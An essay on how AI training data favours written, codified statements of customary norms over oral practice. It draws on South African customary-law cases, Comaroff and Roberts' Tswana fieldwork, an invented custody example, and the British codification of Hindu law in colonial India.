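# Written-source bias in AI training data and the loss of oral normative practice

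## The argument and the terms it needs

Many communities keep their rules about marriage, inheritance, land and respect mainly in speech and practice. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about those rules, but the language models behind them learned mostly from text. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether Tsonga custom in South Africa requires a husband to get his first wife's consent before he marries a second wife.

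Two kinds of source could answer the question. One is written material. South Africa's Constitutional Court decided this point in MM v MN in 2013, and anyone can read the judgment, the statute on customary marriage and the commentary on both. The other is the people who live by Tsonga custom: wives, husbands, the relatives who negotiate marriages and the traditional leaders who settle quarrels.

The judges in this case asked for evidence of Tsonga custom, and the sworn statements disagreed. Some witnesses said that the first wife must consent to her husband marrying again, others that she need not. There was also evidence that a family might persuade a reluctant wife, and that it could matter whether she had a good reason to refuse. The court found that custom required the husband to inform her, and then developed the law so that he needs her consent. A chatbot that answers "yes, he needs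 her consent" gives South African law correctly but leaves out the persuasion and the disagreement, which were a large part of how the witnesses described their own rule.

### Norms, habits and two versions of customary law

Oral normative practice means the rules that a community transmits, argues over and applies mainly by speech and example. A codified norm is a rule fixed in an authoritative text, such as a scripture, a statute, a judgment or a handbook. The same rule can exist in both forms. A fully literate community can have a great deal of oral normative practice, because "oral" describes how people pass on and use the rule, not whether they can read.

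Lawyers who work on African custom make a related distinction between living and official customary law. Living customary law is the set of rules that a community now treats as binding, whether or not anyone has written them down. Official customary law is the version in statutes, judgments, codes and textbooks. The border between them is blurry, because a judgment may describe living practice well when the court issues it but become outdated as the practice changes.

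A norm is also more than a habit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the two by how people respond when someone deviates. Eating at sunset is a habit if most households in a village do it and nobody minds when one eats at nine. But the village has a norm that elders sit first if people rebuke a young man who sits before them and think they are entitled to do so.

In real cases, it is harder to tell a rule from what people happen to do. In Mabena v Letsoalo, a South African case of 1998, a bride's mother rather than her father had negotiated and received lobolo, the wealth that a groom's family gives to the bride's. When asked whether this followed Pedi custom, a witness said that customs differ and that it depends on the individual. The court accepted the arrangement without really asking whether other Pedi families regarded it as a rule or whether one household had simply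 done what it could. Text that only describes what people do tends to leave the same question open.

Written-source bias is the error of taking written statements of a community's norms as representative of the norms it follows. The historian Ada Palmer and the security technologist Bruce Schneier give an example from ancient Rome in *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay published in The Guardian in April 2026 and available on Schneier on Security. Cicero wrote a tenth of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". Later readers concluded that Romans in general cared deeply about their republic. Even if everything Cicero wrote was accurate, those readers were wrong to infer what the population thought from the texts that survived.

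### How a language model learns about a custom

Developers begin with a training corpus, a very large collection of text and sometimes speech or images. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The procedure does not give a wife's account of Tsonga marriage more weight because she lives by the rule, or a textbook's account less because it is out of date. What the model learns depends on which statements the corpus contains, how often they appear, and in what context.

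Developers then post-train the model by showing it examples of good answers, collecting ratings of its replies, or having another model judge the replies against written principles. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) compares the whole sequence to teaching a child, who goes from babbling to fluency and then to following instructions and holding a conversation, though Varshney admits the comparison is imperfect. If the company that made the model allows it, people who build applications on the model can also teach it social norms, laws and customs. Many chatbots now also search the web before they answer, which gives them newer information, but still from web pages.

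A language model can give common answers even more often than they appear in its training data. Deepak Varuvel Dennison, a doctoral student at Cornell University who studies responsible AI, calls this "mode amplification". His October 2025 Aeon essay, *Holes in the web*, gives the example of a corpus in which 60% of the favourite foods mentioned are pizza, 30% pasta and 10% biriyani. A model asked for a favourite food a hundred times will tend to answer "pizza" more than sixty times, and may never answer "biriyani". The excess comes mostly from choices made after pretraining, when developers set a chatbot to favour its likelier words and when post-training rewards a narrow range of replies. Dennison attributes it to training on next-token prediction, but the pretraining penalty is smallest when the model gives pizza a probability of exactly 0.6. Whatever the cause, a minority account of a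 customary rule can be in the corpus and still never reach a user.

### Five premises

The argument that written sources will weaken oral practice by way of AI has five steps:

1. Language models learn a community's norms mainly from text.
2. That text over-represents codified norms and the statements of elites, such as clergy, officials, lawyers and educated writers.
3. The models' answers carry the same skew.
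4. People and institutions rely on those answers.
5. Oral normative practice therefore loses authority.

Models learn mainly from text, but this does not show that they learn mainly from scripture and statute. People also complain about their in-laws on forums, anthropologists transcribe disputes, novelists describe weddings, and in MM v MN a court published the disagreements of the people who lived under the rule. Whether codified statements outweigh all of this is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between Tsonga marriage and Hindu inheritance. Even if the corpus is skewed, the model's answers may not be, because post-training could teach it to say that practice varies and to ask which district or family the user has in mind.

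According to *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, millions of Muslims consult language models for guidance on Islamic law. *Large Language Models and International Law* anticipates that lawyers may use the models to identify rules of customary international law. Custom there means the practice of states, not of villages, but identifying its rules is also ascertainment, the process by which a court or other outsider finds out what a customary rule is.

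Institutions can also add their own bias. Dennison, in the Aeon essay, reports a conversation with a senior leader behind a chatbot that serves more than eight million farmers in four countries. The chatbot draws mostly on advisories from governments and development organisations, which rely on research literature. The leader acknowledged that some local practices might work well but are left out of the answers because no researcher has documented them. Using recognised sources gives the organisation a defence if the advice goes wrong. The example concerns farming rather than norms, but it shows a preference for official text that a larger corpus would not correct.

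The last step, from reliance to lost authority, is the hardest to establish because schools, courts, churches and migration were displacing oral practice long before chatbots existed. Dennison himself says that generative AI is not the root cause. Whether a loss of authority would be bad is a separate question. For example, a first wife who wants a veto over her husband's second marriage may well prefer the official version of Tsonga custom to the one her husband's uncles would give.

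Norms are nonetheless more vulnerable than most kinds of local knowledge, because a norm binds partly through people treating it as binding. If enough members of a community start to defer to another version, the old rule is no longer living customary law, even if every elder can still recite it. The herbal remedy at the start of Dennison's essay is different. His father avoided surgery for a tumour on his tongue, took the traditional remedy in secret and saw the tumour disappear. Dennison remains unsure that the herbs did it, but whether they did does not depend on what anyone believes about them.

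### A missing language, a missing community, the wrong texts

Critics of AI often say a community is "left out" of the training data. The phrase covers three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Developers call a language low-resource when little digital text or speech is available for training, however many people speak it. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) points out that Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has a minimal presence on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large one.

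Training data can include a language, though, and still miss a community that uses it. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, tested how faithfully models reproduce three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. Prompts in the regional language made the output less faithful than English prompts did, by as much as 27 percentage points for the Rajasthani and Bengali material. Part of the explanation may be that the "regional language" for the Rajasthani epic was Hindi, and a model can learn a great deal of Hindi without learning much from the people who perform Pabuji. The study tested storytelling, not rules of marriage or land, but it shows that covering a language does not guarantee covering a tradition. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) raises the same worry about Igbo, which roughly 30 million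 people speak in southern Nigeria, and asks whether models "merely mimic our words while remaining strangers".

In the remaining case, the training data covers the community, perhaps abundantly, but through the wrong texts. This is harder to notice because the model's answers are fluent and can cite respectable authorities. British India is a historical parallel, since Hindus were well documented and the problem was which documents counted as sources of law. According to the law-and-religion site Canopy Forum, judges and textbook writers gave first place among the sources of Hindu law to the Smritis, a class of Sanskrit religious texts, along with commentaries and digests, which are compilations of older rules arranged for courts to use.

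The claims also call for different remedies. Adding Javanese web pages would help with a missing language, but adding more translations of the Sanskrit texts would not help a Hindu caste whose customs depart from those texts, and could well make matters worse.

### Who has argued which part

Dennison comes closest to making the whole argument, but he makes it about knowledge in general. One of his cases touches on norms. The Neeruganti community of Bengaluru in southern India used to manage the city's linked lakes, share out the water fairly and advise farmers on which crops to plant. People now trying to revive the lakes ask Neeruganti elders for advice because nobody has written down what they know. Dennison fears that later generations will learn about the world from AI systems and lose touch with such knowledge.

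Palmer and Schneier, in the Schneier on Security text, discuss unscripted conversation, which makes up the vast majority of speech. Models have minimal access to it, and film and television dialogue is a poor substitute because it is scripted. They worry about manners and habits of thought and don't discuss customary law, but one of their observations applies there too. Online quarrels leave a permanent written trace, while the spoken conversations in which people forgive each other go unrecorded. Much of the scolding, excusing and making up through which people apply a norm happens in such talk.

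The critics in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* also raise questions of consent and power. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University, says that American companies racing Chinese rivals do not want to take the time to consult Indigenous communities. Brian Ritchie, a member of Chapleau Cree First Nation who founded the company kama.ai, says he has not personally seen Indigenous people involved in training AI. According to the article, many traditions are passed down through oral history, which models cannot access, and Sherbert adds that communities keep some knowledge private on purpose. Nick Couldry, co-author of a book on data and colonialism, objects to the taking of data itself. These concerns can conflict. A company that tried to fill the oral history gap in its training data by recording everything it could would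 be taking data, as Couldry objects to, and might expose knowledge that communities chose to keep private.

Among scholars, Varshney comes closest to linking AI training with colonial history. He argues that colonial rule changed what colonised peoples believed about right and wrong, and that companies repeat this when they train models on a supposedly universal ethics. He objects to the form of current methods, which start from explicit instructions and so exclude values "not given as commandments" and "not given in a single book". He says Hindu morality comes mainly through stories in epics and lore. But the epics are also texts, so his distinction is more between commands and stories than between writing and speech.

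Effoduh's *Colonial Judicial Legacy as a Latent Challenge* (2024), on criminal sentencing software in African courts, comes closest to making the link to colonial law. Before colonial rule, he says, custodians kept customary law in memory and courts could learn it from them. English law then displaced much of it, and sentencing tools trained on statutes derived from English law would erode it further. In his account, the written source is a foreign law that displaced custom, whereas the courts in British India applied what they took to be the Hindus' own law.

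Other authors also draw the colonial parallel. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) compares language technology with the dictionaries and grammars of colonial rule, the Igbo study refers to colonial schooling, and *Insidious by Design* (2026) discusses the marginalisation of African knowledge in universities. No published work seems to connect AI training data with colonial legal codification and trace that connection to a community's own practice, so readers have to assemble the full argument from these sources.

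Some lawyers would draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Ubanyionwu, in *The Paradigm Shift in the Handling of Customary Law Cases in Nigeria*, wants AI to document and codify oral customary law, partly to make judgments consistent across regions. He concedes that Nigeria has more than 250 ethnic groups, that custom varies even within a single group, and that AI systems could oversimplify it and push traditional authorities aside. Doubts about codifying custom predate chatbots, and people who record it carefully have shared them. Napoleon (2019), in *Did I Break It?*, worked from two Indigenous oral histories and then asked whether recording and analysing them had damaged Gitxsan law.

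## What is lost when a spoken rule is written down

In Tswana communities in Botswana and South Africa, people take quarrels about marriage, cattle and land to the kgotla, a public court under a headman or chief. Comaroff and Roberts, an anthropologist and a lawyer, watched these hearings in two chiefdoms, the Kgatla and the Rolong, between 1968 and 1975, and went over older cases with the people involved. *Rules and Processes* (Comaroff and Roberts 1981) describes a loose repertoire of norms that the Tswana call *mekgwa le melao*, ranging from good manners to the inheritance of cattle.

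Earlier writers had divided Tswana norms into *melao*, laws that a chief had made, and *mekgwa*, old customs. Nobody volunteered this distinction, but some Tswana would agree with it when pressed, and might add that a court could punish a breach of *melao* but not of *mekgwa*. When the researchers brought up norms that did not fit, people gave up the distinction or reclassified the norm, and a few said that the whole idea was a Western misunderstanding. A fieldworker who wrote down the first answer would have recorded as Tswana law a distinction that people drew mainly when interviewers asked about it.

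People in a dispute rarely state a rule. They describe what happened in a way that lets listeners recognise the norm they have in mind. A man called Leoke, for example, complained that a relative had stopped his children from cutting bushes on a piece of land. He said he could have understood it if someone had already ploughed there. He was apparently relying on an unstated norm that anyone may cut wood on uncultivated land.

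The other side can accept the norm and dispute the facts, or accept the facts and bring in a different norm. In 1969 a Rolong headman came before his chief for soliciting a gift in return for allocating land. He argued that headmen may receive tribute, and the complainant argued that every member of the community is entitled to the land he needs. They agreed on the facts, and no existing rule covered the case. The chief fined the headman, saying that chiefs and headmen should not sell land like this because it does not serve the Rolong. A handbook compiled in 1970 could have included a rule against such gifts, but that rule came out of the argument between the headman and the complainant.

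Other cases are much more predictable. When two people agree about how they are related and quarrel over something specific, such as cattle trampling a field, the norm usually decides the outcome. One chief called these "open-and-shut cases". The outcome is hard to predict when the parties disagree about the relationship itself, such as whether they were ever married. A handbook could therefore work fairly well for disputes about trampled crops but badly for disputes about marriage. *Principles of Tswana Customary Law*, a review article on the book, repeats the book's caution that other Tswana groups may do things differently.

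### From speech to text

Anyone recording a spoken rule must first choose whom to ask. In 2009 the government of Southern Sudan and the United Nations Development Programme planned for communities to write down their own customary laws with help from trained assistants. *The Politics of Customary Law Ascertainment in South Sudan* (Leonardi, Isser and colleagues, 2011) criticised the plan after fieldwork in three parts of the country. The researchers had often found it harder to talk to people without a strong voice in local society, and they expected the written statements to favour the elite for the same reason.

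People who are asked to state their rules for a written record choose what to say with its audience in mind. In some areas of Southern Sudan, people wanted a written law of their own as a counterweight to the law of larger ethnic groups. Officials wanted the process to leave out practices they considered harmful. What someone drafts for either purpose will differ from what they say in a quarrel with a brother-in-law, even though neither group was trying to deceive anyone. Even without such motives, being asked about rules changes how people speak. The Tswana argue about events in plain first-person speech, but they discuss rules in a formal, impersonal style full of metaphor ("It is our custom that ..."). A visitor who asks about custom will mostly hear the formal style.

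Next, someone has to turn cases into a general rule. The Tswana tend to say that only bogadi, their form of lobolo or bridewealth, makes a man's children members of his family. In 1964 a Kgatla man named Ramaja, who had paid no bogadi, brought his wife before the chief because she had borne children by another man. The chief blamed her for the breakdown of the marriage, gave Ramaja his own children and left the others with her. In another Kgatla case, the court found that a couple had been married but gave the children to the mother's family because no bogadi had been paid. In 1969–70, two Rolong men who had not paid kept their children because they had behaved properly and provided for their families. A third man lost his case in the same period, although his witnesses said he had paid, because the chief thought he had not behaved as a husband and accepted that the cattle were compensation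 for a pregnancy.

A handbook writer could record the rule as people state it, but several of these decisions contradict it. Or the writer could infer from the decisions that good conduct matters more than payment, but the Tswana don't put it that way. Comaroff and Roberts point out that a norm that fails in one Tswana case goes back into the repertoire, and someone else can use it next year. In a system of written precedent, however, lawyers may treat that norm as wrong.

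When a spoken rule is written down, its procedure and timing are easy to leave out. Ngema (2013) describes theleka, a custom among Xhosa communities in which a wife's father or guardian keeps her and her children until her husband finishes paying lobolo. If a summary said only that the children belong with the mother's family when lobolo is unpaid, it would turn a temporary means of getting the husband to pay into a permanent award of the children. Among the Tswana, families may leave the question of bogadi open for decades while a couple gets along. Raising it early can start a fight, but a form with a yes/no box for "married" would force them to answer.

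Much dispute resolution also happens outside any court that keeps records. Van der Waal's *Formal and informal dispute resolution in the Limpopo Province, South Africa* reports that relatives, the police and a civic association play a significant role in the Nkuna area, alongside three levels of traditional court.

Practice keeps changing after a rule is written down, and the text goes out of date. Isaac Schapera wrote his *Handbook of Tswana Law and Custom* (1938) as a guide for colonial magistrates. Twenty-five years later a new Kgatla chief, Linchwe II, took office and stopped giving the eldest son the larger share of a dead man's unallocated cattle. Eldest sons were supposed to use that share to look after the family. Linchwe said they now kept it for themselves, so he divided the cattle equally. Many Kgatla objected that his rulings would cause the selfishness he complained of. The courts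 later applied his rule regularly, though people still criticised it.

A text can also preserve a rule that people never adopted. In 1969 Kebalepile, an unpopular Rolong chief, announced three new laws. An official gazette would still list them, but nobody enforced them, and when the researchers asked about them in 1975, people denied that he had ever made them.

### Twenty custody disputes (an invented example)

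In an invented example, the elders of a district hear 20 disputes about children whose father has not paid bridewealth. They give the children to the mother's family in 12 cases and to the father in 5. In the other 3 they find another arrangement, such as sending an older boy to his father and leaving the younger children where they are. An official compiling a handbook writes, "Where bridewealth is unpaid, the children belong to the mother's family."

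Anyone who applies this sentence to the 20 cases gets 12 right, or 60%, and no other single answer does better. A reader who knew the exact proportions and guessed each outcome as often as it occurs would expect to be right only 44.5% of the time (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445). So the official has not been careless, and a note that "practice varies" would not help anyone predict the next case. But all eight errors favour the mother's family, which would receive more under the handbook's rule than the elders awarded.

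The elders' reasons would help. Suppose they mainly ask whether the father has supported the child. He had done so in 6 of the cases, and they gave him the children in 5 of those. If the handbook included an exception for fathers who had supported the child, it would be right in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%.

Ten years later, more young men work in town. They put off paying bridewealth but send money home for their children. The elders hear another 20 disputes and reason much as they did before.

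| Cases | Mother's family | Father | Other arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20: father had supported the child (6) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| First 20: he had not (14) | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Later 20: father had supported the child (12) | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Later 20: he had not (8) | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The one-sentence rule is now right in only 8 of the 20 cases, or 40%, although no elder has changed his mind. The version with the exception is still right in 16. If the elders start to weigh something new, such as where the child goes to school, that version will become less accurate too, and people who read only the handbook will not know.

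The handbook could state the norm correctly and still be a poor guide to what will happen to a particular child. If a visitor asked these elders for their custom, they might well give the handbook's sentence themselves, just as the Tswana say that bogadi secures a man's children. Everyone might argue from that norm, including in the cases that the father wins.

### A court that wanted law without culture

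Hlophe v Mahlalela (1998) shows what can happen when a judge insists on separating rules from the practice around them. South Africa's Transvaal High Court had to decide whether a father's failure to pay lobolo in full affected the custody of his child under Swazi custom. One expert testified that custody goes to the father whether or not he has paid. Another expert and the grandparents said that the child goes to the maternal grandmother if the payment is incomplete, which was also the rule in the published literature.

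The expert who agreed with the grandparents was a Swazi chief's daughter, whom the provincial government had appointed to help revive Swazi customs. The literature included work by Hilda Kuper, an anthropologist famous for her studies of the Swazi. The court discounted both. It described some publications as "written from a cultural rather than a legal perspective" and said that the witness "does not or cannot differentiate between cultural practices and Swazi law". It concluded that it could not determine what the Swazi rule was, and that this hardly mattered because the common law governed custody and the child's interests came first.

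The court was right to look for more than habit, but it could have used Hart's test and asked how other families would treat a father who took the child without paying. Instead it seems to have wanted witnesses who already distinguished law from culture, a requirement that most of the Tswana whom Comaroff and Roberts interviewed would also have failed. Chuma Himonga, a scholar of African customary law, objected that the rules about lobolo had lost their context in family life. The judgment does not make clear whether payment decides custody or is one consideration among several.

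The judge also disliked the rule, saying that it "smacks of" child trafficking. He could have found that the custom existed and then refused to apply it. Later readers would then have a description of Swazi practice and a reason for overriding it. Instead, they have a finding that nobody could establish the practice. In Mabena v Letsoalo, the lobolo case of the same year, the court was far less demanding about a custom whose result fitted the new Constitution. The standard of proof seems to have depended on the result. Courts have since become more willing to listen to people who live by a custom. In *Mbungela v Mkabi* (2019), the Supreme Court of Appeal relied on their direct evidence, without any experts.

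### Whether words can carry the rest

Better recording would recover much of what the handbook and the judgment left out, since exceptions, reasons and procedures can all be written down. But a text may not be able to convey how to judge whether a man has "behaved as a husband". People who grew up in the community may recognise such behaviour when they see it and still be unable to define it for a stranger.

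Language models provide some indirect evidence. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can pass a concept to another in words. The sender gets a description of a concept, such as a joke that ends with a surprise, and marks which texts fit it. The receiver sees only the marked texts and writes its own description. The researchers then use both descriptions to mark new texts and measure how closely the marks agree. They tested 1,270 concepts with fourteen models of different sizes, and searched for the best wording of each description so that clumsy phrasing would not explain a failure.

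For 321 concepts, transmission already met the standard the researchers set with simple mechanical rules, and for 884 it was still improving as the models got stronger. For the remaining 65, it levelled off below the standard. GPT-5.6, which is stronger than any of the fourteen models, did not bring any of these up to the standard, and adding examples to the description barely helped. Concepts that depend on awareness of identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes, were over-represented among the 65. But they made up only 23%, or about fifteen concepts, so social groups explain only part of the limit.

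People seem to apply many of these concepts consistently. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and in 76% of those 37, people agreed moderately or well about which texts fit. This doesn't show that people have knowledge that can't be put into words, because some of the studies used trained annotators, who had presumably received instructions in words. Conversely, among the 679 concepts that have human studies and that models transmit well or increasingly well, people agreed poorly on 53%.

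Most of the concepts are qualities of texts such as jokes, stories, news pages and peer reviews, and none of the domains deals with marriage, land or kinship. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about community norms. It does, however, make it more plausible that even a very good written instruction can fail to teach a model some judgments that depend on knowing a group.

### Is writing really the problem?

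The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Walter Ong both argued, roughly, that speech is naturally flexible and writing naturally rigid. Goody and Ian Watt, in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), gave the example of the Tiv of Nigeria. British administrators had written down Tiv genealogies because people cited them in court. Forty years later, the Tiv said the records were wrong, while officials trusted them because they were written records. The Tiv had kept adjusting their genealogies to fit the current relations between groups, without noticing. Goody later argued that writing also pushes law towards general rules, detached from particular situations. Ong went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), claiming that writing restructures human thought.

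Ruth Finnegan, who worked among the Limba of Sierra Leone, rejected any such great divide. People without writing also reflect on language and think in the abstract, and speech can be as fixed as print. She noted that Somali reciters memorise poems word for word. Brian Street, drawing on fieldwork in Iranian villages, argued in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984) that literacy has no effects independent of the institutions and people who use it.

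The African evidence mostly supports Finnegan and Street. The Tswana have very general spoken norms, such as "the voice of a dead man is not transgressed". The Kgatla chief's court had kept written case records since at least 1954, sometimes taking down statements verbatim, but its decisions remained as flexible as Ramaja's case suggests. In Southern Sudan, Leonardi and colleagues found chiefs citing written statutes to give their penalties authority, though most of their decisions bore little resemblance to the statutes.

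A norm freezes when an outsider extracts a general rule from it and a court or official then gives that text authority over the people who argue about the rule. Writing alone does not have this effect. A verbatim record of a hearing is also writing, and it preserves far more of the argument than a handbook does. But Goody's point about the Tiv still holds, since even a perfect transcript goes out of date.

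### Whose spoken version?

Spoken accounts have an elite bias too. In the kgotla, explicit statements of the rules usually come from the headman, the chief or senior men who are watching the case. Someone who writes down only those statements, however accurately, will record the views of older men.

Hearings include other voices, though not on equal terms. In 1965 a Kgatla woman named Nkidi complained to the chief that her husband was neglecting her. Her father-in-law denied it, but the chief told him to set aside cattle for her support. The next year her husband went to the same court, and the chief dissolved the marriage and sent her back to her own relatives. Her father-in-law kept the cattle. Unlike a list of rules, a transcript would preserve her complaint, but men decided the case both times.

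Leonardi and colleagues argue that poorer litigants in Southern Sudan did better with chiefs who were nearby and flexible, because courts there could not enforce a binding rule against powerful people. They take seriously the opposing argument that a fixed written law might protect people like Nkidi better. Their own argument is weaker for a country whose courts can enforce their orders.

It also matters which rule gets written down. The Tswana's stated norm is that a divorced wife gives up her house, her field and the cattle that supported her. That is roughly what happened to Nkidi. But when another Kgatla wife, Mmalegwale, divorced a husband who had beaten her, the chief let her stay in the homestead with her children and assigned the cattle to her household, even though she had admitted using sorcery on him. A magistrate following a handbook that contained only the stated norm would have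 sent her away with nothing.

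## How British courts in India came to rule by scripture and digest

The English East India Company began as a trading corporation, but by the 1760s it had an army and controlled much of eastern India. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which gave it the right to collect land revenue and responsibility for civil justice. Company officials then had to settle disputes about marriage and inheritance among millions of people whose rules they did not know.

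Alexander Dow, an East India Company officer who wrote a history of India, wanted British courts there to use English law. He argued that India's religious communities would not submit to one another's laws, so only the conqueror's could keep the peace. Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, thought imposing English law would be coercive, and dangerous while the Company's hold on the country was weak. On 21 August 1772 his government adopted a Judicial Plan. In *The creation of Anglo-Hindu law* (2012), Rosane Rocher treats the plan as the birth of Anglo-Hindu law, the version of Hindu law that British courts applied.

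The plan covered lawsuits about inheritance, marriage, caste and other religious usages. Its main clause required judges to "invariably" follow the laws of the Koran for Muslims and those of "the Shaster" for Gentoos, the British word for Hindus (quoted in Jain 2023, *Unintended consequences of early British attempts to administer "Gentoo" laws*).

"Shaster" is an English spelling of the Sanskrit word shastra. Ludo Rocher explains in *Reinterpreting Texts* (2012) that the word is a collective name for a very large literature on dharma, all the rules by which a Hindu must live. Only some of those rules are law in the English sense. Their authors wrote them as precepts for right conduct, not as statutes for a court to enforce.

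Muslim rulers had let Hindus follow their own laws but, as Jain points out, had never undertaken to enforce them. Village assemblies, caste councils and guilds heard most disputes. When the Company began enforcing Hindu law, its judges had to know what it was.

Cohn's *Law and the Colonial State in India* describes how the new courts divided the work. In each district, a British official called the collector, who also ran tax collection, presided over the civil court and established the facts from documents and witnesses' statements. His Indian assistant and a pandit, a Hindu scholar, then found the law that applied. If the parties were Muslims, a maulvi, a Muslim scholar, did so. The British assumed that both traditions had texts that amounted to codes, in which a specialist could look up the relevant part. Relatives and neighbours could testify about events, as in a Tswana kgotla, but a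 scholar was supposed to find the rule in a text.

### Eleven pandits and a translation of a translation

Hastings commissioned eleven pandits from different parts of Bengal to compile a digest. The historian Kiran Kumbhar, in a column for The Wire, traces how their work reached English readers. The pandits began in Calcutta in May 1773 and by early 1775 had finished a Sanskrit text, the *Vivadarnavasetu*, roughly "bridge across the ocean of litigation". The British could not yet read Sanskrit, so one of the pandits explained the text aloud in Bengali and a Muslim writer put the explanation into Persian. Nathaniel Halhed, a Company employee, then translated the Persian into English as the *Code of Gentoo Laws*, published in 1776.

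The pandits had to choose which sentences to include, even if, as Halhed assured readers, they took their text sentence by sentence from Sanskrit originals without adding or leaving out anything. Jain notes that only two of the eleven had written on the shastras before, and that Bengal's scholars at the time mainly studied logic. The text covered the topics Hastings expected to come up in the district courts, such as debt, inheritance, rent and boundaries, in an order that matched no earlier shastra. Kumbhar cites the historian Nandini Bhattacharyya-Panda, who regards the pandits less as collaborators than as "paid informants trying to answer questions that they did not always understand".

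The officials also misjudged what kind of literature the shastras were. A question about inheritance could have several respectable answers, depending on which text and which commentator a scholar followed, but Halhed's Code often gave only one. J. H. Nelson, a later critic in the Madras civil service, complained that the compilers had presented a single lawgiver's opinion as authoritative even where most others disagreed. The Code also attributed the *Mitakshara*, one of the most respected commentaries in India, to an author called "Mirtekhara-Kar", apparently a garbled form of the book's title.

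William Jones, who became a judge in Calcutta in 1783, read the Sanskrit original and concluded that a translation at third hand "must be, as you will easily imagine, very erroneous". According to *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India*, a chapter of *Women and Colonial Law*, he also disliked the Code because it left judges dependent on the pandits, who could find an authority for almost anything in the "ocean" of shastra. He wanted a fuller digest that would let an English judge check what the pandits told him.

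A senior Bengali scholar, Jagannatha Tarkapanchanana, compiled the digest under Jones's supervision. After Jones died in 1794, H. T. Colebrooke, a Company official who had been collecting revenue in rural Bengal, took over the translation. Rocher and Rocher say the government wanted the work as a foundation for uniform court decisions. According to the Pandit Project, a database of Sanskrit authors and works, the compilation had nine sections, and Colebrooke translated the two on contract and succession. The English version appeared in 1798 as *A Digest of Hindu Law on Contracts and Successions*.

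Colebrooke had his own doubts about the digest, and in 1810 he published translations of two older works on inheritance, the *Mitakshara* and the *Dayabhaga*. Both probably date from the twelfth century and comment on the same body of smritis, but they disagree. The *Mitakshara* makes a son a co-owner of the joint family's estate at birth, while the *Dayabhaga* gives the next generation property rights only when the previous owner dies or becomes incapable.

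Colebrooke derived two "schools" of Hindu law from this disagreement, the Dayabhaga school in Bengal and the Mitakshara school nearly everywhere else, with regional branches. Jain says the division had no basis in the tradition, and that scholars are not sure whether people in Bengal followed the *Dayabhaga* when Colebrooke translated it. The Company sent his book to every civil court in the Bengal Presidency, the province governed from Calcutta. Courts kept using it until the Hindu Succession Act of 1956.

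### Why officials preferred books

Jones said he wanted judges to decide Indian disputes "without uncertainty". In principle, a written text would lead judges in different districts to the same answer and let an appeal court tell when one of them had made a mistake. It would also protect against bribery, which officials feared whenever they had to rely on a pandit's word. Some pandits probably did take bribes. But two honest pandits who followed different commentators could also give opposite answers, and a judge who thought there was only one right answer might easily have suspected corruption.

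English legal practice made religious texts seem the natural place to look for law. In England, church courts dealt with several of the matters that Hastings reserved for Hindu and Muslim law. Jain reports the view that Hastings and his colleagues carried this division over to India. Local scholars may have encouraged them by advising that questions of caste and religious institutions came under the shastras.

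Hastings was also responding to the belief, held by many Europeans, that India had never had real law, only the will of despots. Robert Orme, who wrote a history of the Company's wars, had reported in the 1750s that India had no digests or codes, that custom and religion regulated people's lives, and that each province had fifty Hindu sects with different observances. His report described practice more accurately in some ways than the Judicial Plan did, but Cohn quotes it as part of the case that Indians lived under arbitrary rule. Hastings answered that case in a 1774 letter to Lord Mansfield, England's chief justice, in which he rejected the claim that Hindus had no written laws. He was defending Hindus against an insult, but in doing so he accepted that a people's law had to be written to count.

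### Whose norms the texts contained

The shastras were written and interpreted mostly by Brahmin men. J. D. M. Derrett, a historian of Hindu law quoted in *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India*, says that the texts contain "little or nothing" about the customs of forest and hill tribes, of untouchables on the fringe of Hindu society, or of mlecchas, the Sanskrit word for foreigners and outsiders. He adds that the writers generally ignored communities that did not trace descent through the father. One text on adoption mentions Malabar, on the south-west coast, where a man's heir was his sister's son, but describes this as a strange custom of wicked people.

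Halhed's Code had a chapter on women that said a man must keep his wife in subjection day and night. Halhed, embarrassed by it, explained in his preface that the Brahmins who compiled it were very old. Elsewhere in India, some communities gave wives an equal share of the couple's property, allowed divorce and encouraged widows to remarry. These customs rarely appeared in the shastras. Some of the texts were more favorable to women, however. The *Mitakshara* defined a woman's own property broadly enough to include what she inherited or bought. A court could therefore misrepresent the texts as well as the people, depending on which passages it used.

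Besides leaving groups out, the courts brought some of them under rules they had never followed. D. A. Washbrook, a historian of South India, argues that British power extended Hindu law over large areas of society that "had not known it before" or had long followed more local, non-scriptural customs. In an ordinary inheritance suit, for example, one of two brothers might see that the shastras would give him more than their caste's own rule, and ask for Hindu law. The other brother would then have to convince a British judge that their caste had a different rule. If he failed, the case would be a precedent against the next family from that caste.

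Derrett calls the British "patrons" of the shastra and shows that scholars also wrote new works for them in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. One of these, the *Malayala Vyavahara Mala*, almost certainly dates from the years when the Company had just acquired Malabar and needed a book to govern it by. A British judge, A. C. Burnell, rediscovered it in 1877, and it became the basis of a digest of south Indian law. Later readers could thus mistake a text written for the British for independent evidence of what people in Malabar had always done.

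### After the pandits

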